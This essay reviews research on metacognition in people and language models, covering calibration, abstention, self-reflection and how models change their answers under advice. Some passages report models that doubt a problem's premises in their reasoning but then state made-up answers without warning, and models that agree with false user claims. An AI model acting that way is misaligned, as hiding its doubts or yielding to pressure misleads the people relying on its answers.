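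The volunteers also recorded what happened when a response contained a mistake. With the Brown prompt, the model made 24 mistakes, correctly diagnosed 14 and improved its answer in 12 cases. With the other prompts combined, it made 43, diagnosed 12 and improved its answer in 7 cases. This is the study's best evidence that the prompt helps with self-correction, and it indicates that the weak point is finding the error. Under the other prompts, the model acknowledged that something might be wrong in 22 of the 43 cases but often couldn't identify what. However, the numbers are small. With step-by-step reasoning alone, the model improved its answer after 3 of 12 mistakes, too few for a reliable comparison with 12 of 24 under the Brown prompt.

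Such experiments can show that a model has abilities it doesn't use by default, but not that it would use them without instructions. Nor can they show that a paragraph headed "monitoring" reports actual monitoring, since the model writes one whether or not it has detected a problem. Liu and colleagues observe that AI researchers often call it "metacognition" whenever a model reflects on an output and revises it, although this only loosely matches what psychologists mean by the word. *Think²* itself recommends training models in these habits, because prompts alone have a limited ability to make a model regulate itself.

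The router raised Qwen3's accuracy at predicting the output of short programs from 55.9% to 57.9%, but lowered it on MBPP, and lowered Llama-3's score on CorrectBench by almost 11 points. The researchers think it classified questions by their surface features and sent short but tricky ones down the fast route, which the model could not then leave.

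## Whether thinking about thinking is a second axis

People who say that machines lack metacognition usually mean that a system could think for any length of time and still be a poor judge of its own thoughts. On their view, thinking about thinking is a separate axis from the one that runs from fast to slow. The two are easy to confuse in a reasoning model because it checks its work in the same stream of text in which it solves the problem.

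The claim that thinking about thinking is a second axis can mean that how well a system monitors and controls its thinking is separate from how fast it thinks, or that deliberate self-reflection is separate from both. For example, a student may learn French words slowly and carefully, and know which ones they are likely to forget, but never ask whether to go on learning French. Showing that monitoring is separate from speed would not show that self-reflection is separate from monitoring. But the first claim is easier to test, because researchers have measured monitoring in people and machines that think for different lengths of time.

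### Four combinations

The argument for the more modest claim goes as follows:

1. "Fast" and "slow" describe how a process runs: automatically, or with the help of working memory.
2. "Object level" and "meta level" describe what a process is about: the task, or the thinking about the task.
3. All four combinations exist.
4. Knowing how much slow thinking a system does tells us little about how well it monitors and controls its thinking.
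5. Thinking about thinking is therefore a second axis.

The table gives a human example and a machine example for each combination.

| | About the task | About the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | "24" comes to mind for the lily pond; AlphaZero's network rates a move | A feeling of knowing; a small network flags an answer as probably wrong |
| Slow | Working out that the lake was half covered the day before; AlphaZero's search | Drawing up a revision timetable; SOFAI's controller reviewing its recent routes |

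A feeling of knowing is the sense that a name is in one's memory even though one can't recall it. It arises without effort, and it is about one's memory rather than the person named. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) compares such feelings to error detectors in AI. In a system called NASR, one neural network fills in a sudoku, a second marks the squares that look wrong, and a symbolic solver then corrects them. The second network doesn't identify what is wrong with those squares or how to fix them.

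A crude error detector can still be useful. Shakarian cites a system that turns word problems into equations and passes suspicious answers to a stronger language model. Fewer than half of the answers it flagged were wrong, yet its overall accuracy was 88%.

Machine examples of slow thinking about thinking are harder to find. Shakarian reports very little work on AI systems that regulate their own mental resources as people do, and suggests building on belief revision, methods for resolving contradictions in a collection of statements. A fast process would detect the contradiction, and a slower one would work out which statement to give up.

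The table shows that the two distinctions differ, but not that they vary independently. Height and weight are also different measurements, and some tall people weigh less than some short people, but tall people still weigh more on average. If systems that thought for longer always monitored themselves better, we could predict the quality of monitoring from thinking time and would have little practical use for a second axis. Experiments can test whether they do.

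### Grids and ladders

Theorists disagree about how many divisions the mind has and how to arrange them. Shakarian traces the idea that metacognition itself can be automatic or deliberate to Flavell's 1979 article. Nicholas Shea and colleagues developed it in 2014 by asking what each kind is for. In their account, automatic metacognition controls thinking within one person, for example by giving less weight to a shaky memory. Deliberate metacognition puts signals about reliability into a form that people can share. For example, if two people watching for a faint light disagree about whether it appeared, they can say how sure they are and go with the surer person's answer. They may do better together than either would alone.

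This account fits the four-cell table, but several others look more like hierarchies. Stanovich's model has three levels. The autonomous mind produces fast responses. The algorithmic mind carries out slow thinking, such as keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, and intelligence tests mainly measure its capacity. The reflective mind contains a person's goals and thinking habits, and determines whether they use that capacity. Stanovich separates the upper two levels because people can be strong in one and weak in the other. Somebody with a very high IQ may still answer "24" because they seldom bother to check.

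The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (not Steven Sloman, who proposed that fast and slow processing run in parallel) also described three layers: reactive, deliberative and meta-management. A reactive system responds to what is in front of it. A deliberative system considers what might happen if it acted differently. Meta-management monitors the deliberation and might detect that it is repeating itself. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described six levels in *The Emotion Machine* (2006): instinctive reactions, learned reactions, deliberative thinking, reflective thinking, self-reflective thinking and self-conscious emotions. In his example, a woman, Joan, hears a car while crossing a road. Turning towards the sound is an instinctive reaction, and weighing whether to run or go back is deliberative thinking. Thinking afterwards about how she made that choice is reflective thinking, and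 wondering what her friends would think of her falls under self-conscious emotions.

The totals differ partly because these theorists had different purposes. Shea and colleagues were sorting kinds of metacognition, and Stanovich wanted to explain why intelligent people reason badly. Sloman and Minsky were working out how to design a whole mind, and Minsky added a level for each new thing a mind could think about.

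There is also a real disagreement about where fast metacognition belongs. Each ladder puts thinking about thinking above slow thinking, so it has no obvious rung for a feeling of knowing, which is about thinking but fast. Sloman's architecture has a separate "alarm" system, which responds quickly to events in any of the layers and can interrupt them. Thompson's experiments on the feeling of rightness are good evidence that people have some fast process of this sort, so a three-rung ladder leaves something out. But the ladders reflect a dependence that the table doesn't show. Slow metacognition needs the same working memory as other slow thinking, so someone without enough free working memory to reason can't reason about their own reasoning either.

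The fast/slow distinction may also need to be divided. Constantin's essay *Distinctions in Types of Thought* separates effort, explicitness and awareness. A pianist playing a familiar piece is highly focused but makes little effort, and few people can state the rules they follow when they drive. If these features can occur separately, as Melnikoff and Bargh also argue, a machine could be "slow" in one respect and "fast" in another, even leaving metacognition aside.

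### Skill without self-knowledge

A person or machine can be good at a task without being good at judging their own answers, so monitoring is not just part of skill. Blindsight is an extreme example in people. Constantin describes how some blind people can guess where an object is much better than chance while sincerely saying that they see nothing.

Ordinary decisions can also separate how well people decide from how well they judge their own decisions. *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off*, a study in *Psychological Science*, compares ways of deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The fastest way to reach a given accuracy is to stop as soon as one reaches a fixed level of certainty. Computer models and three experiments with university students indicate that this strategy makes people's confidence less accurate.

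A simplified example shows why. Suppose someone always answers once they are 80% sure. They will be right 80% of the time, but since their confidence never varies, the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose they lower their standard as time passes, so that they answer half of the questions at 90% confidence and half at 70%. They are still right 80% of the time, but they take longer on average, and the AUROC rises to about 0.66. Both strategies are equally well calibrated, but confidence under the second is more useful to a listener.

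Language models show a similar separation. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) ranked 20 models by accuracy and by metacognitive sensitivity, and reports that the rankings were roughly inverted. GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy but ninth in sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy and second in sensitivity. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* tested models weakened in different ways, including by shrinking them, damaging their memory and cutting their reasoning short. It found that the reliability of a model's confidence depends strongly on where its ability comes from, not just on how much ability it has.

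*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* warns that a difference in raw sensitivity may reflect only a difference in skill. In signal detection theory, though, greater skill normally makes good monitoring easier. This would tend to put the most accurate models at the top of both rankings, so it can't explain why the rankings were inverted.

AUROC can also fall because a model that improves at a fixed set of questions may first fix the errors it already had doubts about. Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions confidently, 60 of them correctly, and is doubtful about the other 35, of which it gets 10 right. Its AUROC is about 0.85. It then learns to solve 30 of the doubtful questions with confidence and still gets the remaining five wrong. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but its AUROC falls to 0.75, because half of its remaining errors are ones it never doubted. AUROC has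 fallen even though the model is no worse at noticing false beliefs.

### Does slow thinking improve monitoring?

To test whether slow thinking differs from monitoring, researchers have compared models that reason at length with models that don't, and their results conflict. Evidence that skill differs from monitoring doesn't settle this question.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with four ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to reason about a question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence.

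Two of the six datasets were trivia questions, where reasoning does little for accuracy, so they are a good test of whether self-monitoring is independent of accuracy. On one of these, the reasoning version of the GLM model was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but its self-monitoring was better (an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.64).

The researchers then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to find out which parts mattered. They used GPT-4.1 to remove hedging words such as "maybe" in one version, and alternatives and backtracking in another. In a third version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its confidence. The table shows the results on one set of trivia questions. Lower calibration error is better.

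| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |

Removing the alternatives damaged calibration most, while removing the assessment of confidence made little difference. Most of the improvement in monitoring therefore came from slow thinking about the question, and little came from slow thinking at the meta level. This poses a problem for the claim of two independent axes, because slow thinking at the object level improved performance at the meta level.

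Slow thinking could improve a model's calibration by leaving evidence of a question's difficulty in the text. If a model has written down two plausible answers to a trivia question, that is evidence that the question is hard, and the model can read it much as another reader could, without special access to its internal states. De Neys's model similarly predicts that people feel doubt when rival intuitions are about equally strong. The benefit of slow thinking also depends on what a model writes, as well as how much. Adding "Wait" to make the models think for longer did not reliably improve their calibration further, but three examples of slow thinking in the prompt raised the AUROC of the ordinary GLM model from 0.63 to 0.80 on trivia.

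Sha and colleagues, in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, found nearly the opposite. In five experiments with 17 models from five series, larger models reasoned better but did not have better metacognitive sensitivity, and in some series the smallest models had the best. They attribute this to large models' long, deterministic written reasoning, which improves the models' answers but makes it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models' sensitivity got worse.

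Some of this conflict comes from the choice of measure. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues report in *Thinking Out Loud* that training on another model's reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence, which is compatible with the finding that such training lowers *sensitivity*. The table's row for hedging words shows how one can improve while the other worsens. Without those words, the model became overconfident and almost always chose a confidence of either 95% or 65%. But it was generally right when it chose 95% and wrong when it chose 65%, so its AUROC improved.

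The measure can't explain everything, because Yoon and colleagues also found improvements in AUROC. The task probably matters too. Thinking about a trivia question brings up rival names and seldom changes the answer, whereas thinking about a mathematics problem often produces the right answer. This removes many of the errors that a model could have doubted, and leaves a long argument for whatever answer it reached. In all three exceptions among the 36 comparisons, reasoning lowered AUROC on harder multiple-choice questions, and two of the three were in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues explain these exceptions differently. The ordinary models chose 95% confidence when their answer was among the options and 85% when they had to settle for the closest one, so the format of the test revealed their errors to them.

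### Predicting success on longer tasks

In both studies, models judged answers to single questions. An AI agent working on a long task also has to judge, before it finishes, whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with 500 software problems. A model could use tools such as a code editor up to 70 times on each problem, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

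For most of the ten models, estimates of their own success did not improve as they became familiar with a problem, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The four reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success, and some were worse.

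*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found instead that agents' confidence fell as they worked, by about the same amount whether they went on to succeed or fail. A uniform fall like this makes an overconfident agent better calibrated but no better at telling which attempts will fail.

Slow thinking may have helped less here because a half-finished program offers poorer evidence than a list of rival answers. An agent can write a neat fix for the wrong bug with no sign of a problem in its notes. Liu and colleagues cite another negative result, from Hwang and colleagues, who found that reasoning ability did not correlate with how well models judged the difficulty of simple reading tasks.

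### Doubting without acting on it

Monitoring is useful only if it changes what a system does. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered outright. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting everything before the final question in a mathematics or science problem.

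Two reasoning models recognised the need to abstain from answering 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models from which developers had trained them. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where their training had concentrated. They often made up the information a question lacked. Giving one of them more tokens to think made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained on unanswerable ones only as often as before, or less often.

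However, their reasoning often expressed doubts that did not appear in the final answers. A model might note that a problem gives no starting amount, assume one, and then state the result without any warning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. These look like failures of control more than of monitoring. Training could easily produce them, since a model rewarded only for right answers to solvable problems gains nothing by pointing out that a problem has no answer.

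The doubts in the reasoning may not distinguish well between answerable and unanswerable questions, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted these doubts as abstentions, they found more abstentions on unanswerable questions but also more on answerable ones. This was especially true of s1, a model whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself. The results for reasoning are also weak evidence about current models, because they come mainly from two open models from early 2025, and a prompt describing when to abstain improved both.

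Control can also improve when monitoring doesn't. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models received nine job offers in a row. A model gained $1 for each job it accepted and completed, and lost $1 for each one it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many jobs at first, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose because it used its estimates of its chances of success more cautiously, although those estimates remained much too high and it became no better at telling which jobs it could do. If a model accepts only the half of the jobs it is most confident about and succeeds at 65% of them, it earns an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = $0.30 per accepted job, even if it estimated a 90% chance of success on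 each one.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* reports the same kind of split between models. Claude Sonnet was the best of the 20 models at telling its right answers from its wrong ones afterwards, but when it could ask for a hint, it answered directly 98.6% of the time. Gemma 27B was much worse at judging its answers but answered directly only 36.1% of the time. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the two measures was weak (0.17). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to 0.57, so the result does not establish that monitoring and control are independent.

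A single metacognition score would describe both Claude Sonnet and Gemma poorly. If thinking about thinking is an axis, it needs at least two measurements, one for monitoring and one for control.

### One spectrum or two kinds

Practice can turn slow thinking into fast thinking, and it may do the same to metacognition. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, argues that people learn to manage their own minds in much the same way that they learn to play tennis. A driver whose attention tends to wander might start with an explicit instruction to watch for this. At first, each time the driver's attention drifts, they have to recall the instruction and then carry it out. With practice, the drift itself triggers the correction:

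if attention has left the road, then return it to the road

The driver no longer has to retrieve the instruction, so the correction becomes faster and frees working memory. The thesis cites experiments by Ramamurthy and Blaser in which people practised directing their attention to particular places on a screen. They kept doing so later, when neither the display nor the instructions required it. This is good evidence that attention can become automatic, but attending to a screen differs from attending to one's own thoughts. Conway-Smith presents the theory as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

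Conway-Smith concludes that automatic and reflective control form a spectrum, with "fast" and "slow" as operating modes of a single system. This is an objection to drawing sharp lines between the rows of the four-cell table, but it doesn't count against a second axis. The driver's correction is about the driver's own attention both before and after practice. Practice changes how the correction runs but not what it is about, as we would expect if those were separate dimensions. Conway-Smith also draws a sharper division elsewhere in the thesis than this conclusion suggests, treating a gradual improvement in a person's feelings of confidence as categorically different from metacognitive skill, because people can improve in this way without having the goal of managing their own minds.

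That emphasis on goals leads to a stricter definition, which Conway-Smith takes from Lange. In Lange's example, Lucy directs her thoughts to find a coffee shop, which counts only as *cognitive* control because her goal is to find the shop. If she steadies her attention on her breathing for its own sake, that is *metacognitive* control. By this standard, SOFAI's controller is not metacognitive, because its goal is a good route. Neither is a reasoning model that backtracks to get the right answer, so the column for thinking about thinking would lose nearly all its machine examples.

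The stricter definition suits the study of meditation, for which Lange proposed it, but works less well here. Under that definition, a student who tests herself on French words and restudies the weak ones is using metacognitive control if she wants to remember the words, but only cognitive control if she wants to pass an exam. She monitors and controls her learning in the same way in both cases. Nelson and Narens's scheme describes what she is doing regardless of her goal.

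### Does slow thinking already involve thoughts about thoughts?

A deeper objection is that one of the four cells, slow thinking purely about the task, may be empty. Slow thinking, as Evans and Stanovich define it, involves keeping suppositions apart from beliefs. If that means thinking of a supposition as a supposition, then every slow thought is partly a thought about a thought.

Psychologists have had a version of this argument about pretend play. A child can pretend that a banana is a telephone while still knowing that it is a banana. Alan Leslie, whose idea of decoupling Stanovich borrowed, argued that pretending already draws on the ability to represent mental states. Josef Perner replied that a child can keep a real situation and an imagined one apart without understanding that the imagined one exists only in somebody's mind.

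AlphaZero is a clear example for Perner's side. It stores the positions in its search tree separately from the one on the board, so it never mixes them up and doesn't need to represent that it is supposing something. Slow thinking can therefore be purely about the task.

The objection is stronger for people when their slow thinking begins with a doubt. Someone who first thinks "24" and then reconsiders has already judged that their own answer might be wrong. In the default-interventionist model, this happens every time slow thinking overrides a fast answer, so monitoring and slow thinking will usually occur together in people, though they are different things. They aren't linked this way in AlphaZero, because it searches before every move and doesn't need a doubt to start.

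## Whether deliberate self-reflection is more than thinking about thinking

People can doubt an answer, check it and correct it without asking whether they should be working on the question at all. The word "reflection" covers both the checking and the asking, so people may assume that anything able to check its own work can also reconsider its aims.

Maya has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. For years she has predicted which of her promises she would keep, and she has never been wrong. On Thursday she correctly predicts that she will break this one, but she has not yet decided whether to break it. She could now do three things that people might call self-reflection.

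| Activity | Her question | What would help her answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking her states | "What am I likely to do?" | Her record, and the excuses she notices herself preparing |
| Regulating her thinking | "How should I think this over?" | Knowing that she thinks badly when she is tired |
| Making up her mind | "Shall I help?" | Her promise, her friend's need, and what else depends on Saturday |

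Psychologists call tracking and regulating "monitoring" and "control". Maya's monitoring is perfect, and her control may be good too if she leaves hard choices until the morning, but she could still reach Saturday without deciding anything.

### Predicting and deciding

The philosopher Richard Moran gave an influential account of this difference in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks Maya whether she believes her friend needs help, she will normally think about her friend's situation, such as how much furniture there is and who else is coming, rather than search her mind for a belief to report. Moran calls this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the world, and settles what she believes by answering that second question.

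*Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) extends Moran's account to action. Someone who says "I'm going to lose my temper" makes the kind of prediction an onlooker could make, whereas someone who promises to stay calm makes a commitment. People sometimes learn about their own attitudes as an onlooker would, for instance when they notice from their behaviour a bias that they reject, which Rousse describes as a belief they find in themselves but do not endorse.

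Predictions and decisions also go wrong in different ways. If Maya predicts that she will stay at home and then goes to help, her prediction was wrong. But her decision to help may have been right even if she then stays at home, in which case her mistake was failing to carry it out.

A decision also has to last. Rousse lists six abilities that make someone answerable for what they think: following the norms of a practice, committing to claims about what is true, keeping those commitments over time, noticing when these conflict with each other or with new evidence, revising them when they prove mistaken, and explaining all this to others. If Maya decides on Thursday to help her friend move, she should not have to decide again on Friday. An invitation to a party on Saturday now conflicts with her decision. She should change her mind if her friend hires a removal firm, but not just because the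 party sounds fun.

In a 1971 paper on free will, Harry Frankfurt described desires about desires. For example, Maya may want to stay in bed on Saturday but also want that desire not to determine what she does. Frankfurt thought that a creature with no such preferences about its own motives would not be a person. Christine Korsgaard goes further and asks whether a desire provides a good reason to act. Maya's wish to be less lazy could be just another feeling she notices in herself. But if she judges that a lie-in is no reason to let a friend down, she has rejected the desire as a reason to act, and she can defend that judgement to other people.

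On this view, making up one's mind is distinct because it creates a commitment. Maya could predict her behaviour perfectly and manage her thinking well without committing to anything her friend could hold her to.

### Is there an extra level?

Maya can be certain that she will break the promise and still have to decide whether to keep it. A friend who knew her record could be just as certain, and the friend's certainty wouldn't make the decision for her. Maya may be right because she foresees how she will decide, or because she foresees that she will put off deciding until it is too late.

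A better objection is that predicting and deciding are harder to keep apart than Moran suggests. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between observing oneself and deliberating takes place within deliberation. Maya's record should affect her decision, because it gives her a reason to warn her friend or to arrange for a neighbour to help. Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* takes up a related question from critics, who asked what is wrong with viewing oneself as a spectator and whether it evades responsibility. Maya can use the prediction as evidence, but she evades responsibility if she lets it replace the decision and tells her friend, "You know what I'm like."

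Transparency itself causes more trouble for the idea that self-reflection is a further level of thought. If Maya settles what she believes by thinking about furniture, and what to do by thinking about her promise, then she is doing ordinary slow thinking about those things, not thinking about her thinking. Making up one's mind differs from monitoring and control, but on Moran's account it seems to belong below them, at the object level. This doesn't fit schemes such as Minsky's, which put self-reflection near the top of a hierarchy.

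The objection is right about the decision to help on Saturday, but deliberate self-reflection starts from something a person already believes, wants or does. Suppose Maya asks whether to go on making promises just to please people. She first has to notice that she does this, which takes monitoring, because she would never notice it by thinking about furniture. To answer the question, she looks outward again, at how the habit affects her friends. If she decides to stop, she has to apply that decision the next time someone asks for a favour. Each of these steps is familiar, and none needs a special faculty. Self-reflection is distinctive in how it combines them, since Maya finds a commitment of her own, treats it as open to question, and lets the answer change it.

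### Does reflection deserve its reputation?

Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers, including Frankfurt and Korsgaard, expect too much of reflection. One of his arguments is a regress. Suppose Maya must reflect on her belief that her friend will manage without her before relying on it. Her reflection produces a second belief, that the first was well founded. If she can't rely on unexamined beliefs, she must reflect on this one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt's account faces the same problem. If Maya's desire to stay in bed isn't truly her own until she has a desire about it, it is hard to see why the second desire is truly her own without a third.

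Kornblith also doubts that reflection is more reliable than the thinking it checks. People often misjudge why they believe or choose things. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. A shopper who reflected on those explanations might well have become more confident but no more accurate.

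A check helps only if it responds to something the original thinking missed. Suppose 80 of Maya's 100 beliefs about her friends are true. If she reflects on them all and approves 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, she keeps 72 true beliefs and 18 false ones. The share that are true is still 80%. If she instead approves 90% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones, she keeps 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones, and the share rises to 90%. The language models Huang and colleagues tested were closer to the first case, because they couldn't identify which of their answers needed changing.

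A simpler answer to the regress is that it arises only if people must examine every belief before relying on it, which Rousse doesn't require. On his account, people mostly act without deliberating, and they reflect when something goes wrong or somebody challenges them. They need only be able to examine their commitments when the question comes up. They can then rely on a reflective verdict, like any other belief, until there is a reason to doubt it. This stops the regress, but it means accepting Kornblith's point that reflection gives a verdict no special authority.

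Kornblith's point about reliability also applies less directly to decisions than to beliefs. When Maya decides to help, she isn't trying to detect a fact about herself. Her decision is a much worse guide to what will happen on Saturday than her prediction is. But it gives her a reason to set an alarm and turn down the party, and it gives her friend grounds to complain if she doesn't come. Kornblith's doubts still apply to the beliefs she relies on in deciding, such as whether her friend really needs her.

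### Criteria for a machine

Rousse turns the philosophical account into four requirements for an AI system. It must store what it asserts as positions it has taken, so that it can later defend or withdraw them. It must detect conflicts between these positions, and between them and new evidence. It must be motivated to get things right, not merely to produce a smooth reply. And it must revise a position because the position turned out to be wrong, and the revision must last beyond the conversation. He thinks existing research, such as software that tracks and repairs contradictions among stored statements, has made a start on some of these requirements, but that none of it is sufficient.

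The last requirement is that a system revise its view because it has a reason to. When a chatbot replies, "You are right, I was mistaken," Rousse thinks it may only be producing words that suit the conversation. He contrasts this kind of causal updating with revision for a reason. But reasons have causal effects on people too. When Maya learns that her friend has hired a removal firm, the news changes her plans. If revising for reasons is observably different from drifting with the context, the difference should be in what the changes depend on. A system that revises for reasons should change its view more in response to good evidence than to weak evidence, and should not change it in response to pressure that carries no evidence.

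Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test along these lines. He wants to identify commitments without first establishing whether an AI system has beliefs or desires, which he thinks researchers will be unable to do for the foreseeable future. He starts from the idea that what counts as a good strategy depends on one's limits:

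best strategy under limits C = whichever strategy possible under C does best at the goal

A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards a goal if it still uses the best strategy after someone changes C. For instance, a chess program that looks five moves ahead may use a rule of thumb that works well at that depth. If its owner gives it enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead, a different rule may work better. A program that keeps the old rule lacks the capacity, at least for this change. The test runs as follows:

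1. Choose a goal and a task.
2. Find something that limits how well the system does, such as its memory, its time or misleading information.
3. Tighten or loosen that limit.
4. Check whether the system now does as well as anything with the new limit could.
5. Repeat with other limits to find out where it fails.

The change has to make the task harder or easier. Printing an exam on blue paper proves nothing if the student does equally well. If performance stays the same when the task does become harder, researchers should look for signs that the system is compensating, such as a new method or a longer running time.

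Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment. It is necessary because a system that gives up at the first difficulty was never committed, and sufficient because one that keeps adapting in pursuit of a goal is acting as committed agents do. The conditions under which the capacity fails show how strong the commitment is. Suppose one vegan eats meat when starving or when a host serves it, a second only when starving, and a third only when a host serves it. The second and third are each more committed than the first, because each gives in under only some of the conditions that make the first give in. This test doesn't rank the second against the third, since each gives in where the other doesn't.

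It can also distinguish failing to live up to a principle from holding a more lenient one. Two vegans might both eat meat on a desert island, though only one thinks it is wrong. With more willpower, that one might abstain, but the other would still eat because they never meant to refuse meat in that situation.

The test gives mixed results for language models. Fleig-Goldstein reports that when a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, GPT-3 might agree and apologise, while GPT-4 kept to 6. He takes this as evidence of a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. When an image generator is asked for a room with no elephant, it repeatedly apologises and draws another elephant, which he counts as a serious failure.

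The main weakness of the test is that it is easy to pass. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it found ways to do so when unplugged and ordered more bread when it ran out, and that a stream flowing round obstacles might count as weakly committed too. He replies that commitments come in degrees, and that weak ones don't make anything responsible for its actions. This position is consistent, but it means that a system can have the capacity without representing its own strategy, let alone evaluating it.

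The test also holds the goal fixed. It measures how firmly a system holds to an aim and how well it adapts its methods, but deliberate self-reflection also includes giving up an aim for a good reason. A fanatic who pursues one aim through every hardship could pass the test easily without ever having asked whether the aim is worth pursuing. If Maya gave up her habit of making promises to please people, the test would record a weaker commitment to pleasing people, whether she had a good reason or had merely got tired.

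### When language models change their answers

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested what makes language models change their answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100%. This adviser was imaginary, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They then asked Gemma for its final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

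This would be impossible with people, who remember what they said. The researchers could also calculate Gemma's confidence in its first answer from token probabilities instead of asking for it, so the model had no stated confidence to stay consistent with.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% of the time with it visible. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, even when the adviser offered no opinion.

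Gemma favoured its earlier answer because the answer was its own, rather than because an earlier answer might be useful evidence. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Its final answer differed from its first 33.2% of the time with that answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. If anything, another model's answer should be better evidence, because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

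Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown, though. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.

Advice had the opposite effect. If a model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option, its new confidence should be

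p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if p is lower than a. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when it couldn't see its first answer.

| How often the adviser is right | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
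| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually changed answers in which it had less than 77% confidence when an adviser disagreed, even though that adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-option question. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by close to the right amount. When Gemma could see its first answer, opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have.

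These results show that Gemma revised its answers partly in response to reasons. It switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, and less often when it had initially been confident. But it also responded to things that were not reasons, such as whose answer it was looking at and the fact that somebody disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and note that people have it too. All these models are old now, so the effect sizes matter less than the method, which can separate the effects of evidence from those of context.

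The experiment also complicates Rousse's argument that language models lack commitments because they are easily swayed, often accepting a correction even when they were right. Gemma usually kept its answer when challenged, as long as that answer was in view. But this persistence isn't quite the commitment Rousse describes, since it came partly from the answer being Gemma's own. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a later paper, Kumaran (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more closely than the likelihood that the answer is right. If so, people who treat stated confidence as a sign of self-monitoring may partly be seeing how strongly the model holds to its choice.

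### Conflict without revision

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model seemed to detect a conflict but do nothing about it. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply for it, picking the option it had rejected. Right after this choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens that reads the model's unspoken concepts, much more strongly than it did for the version of the model without post-training.

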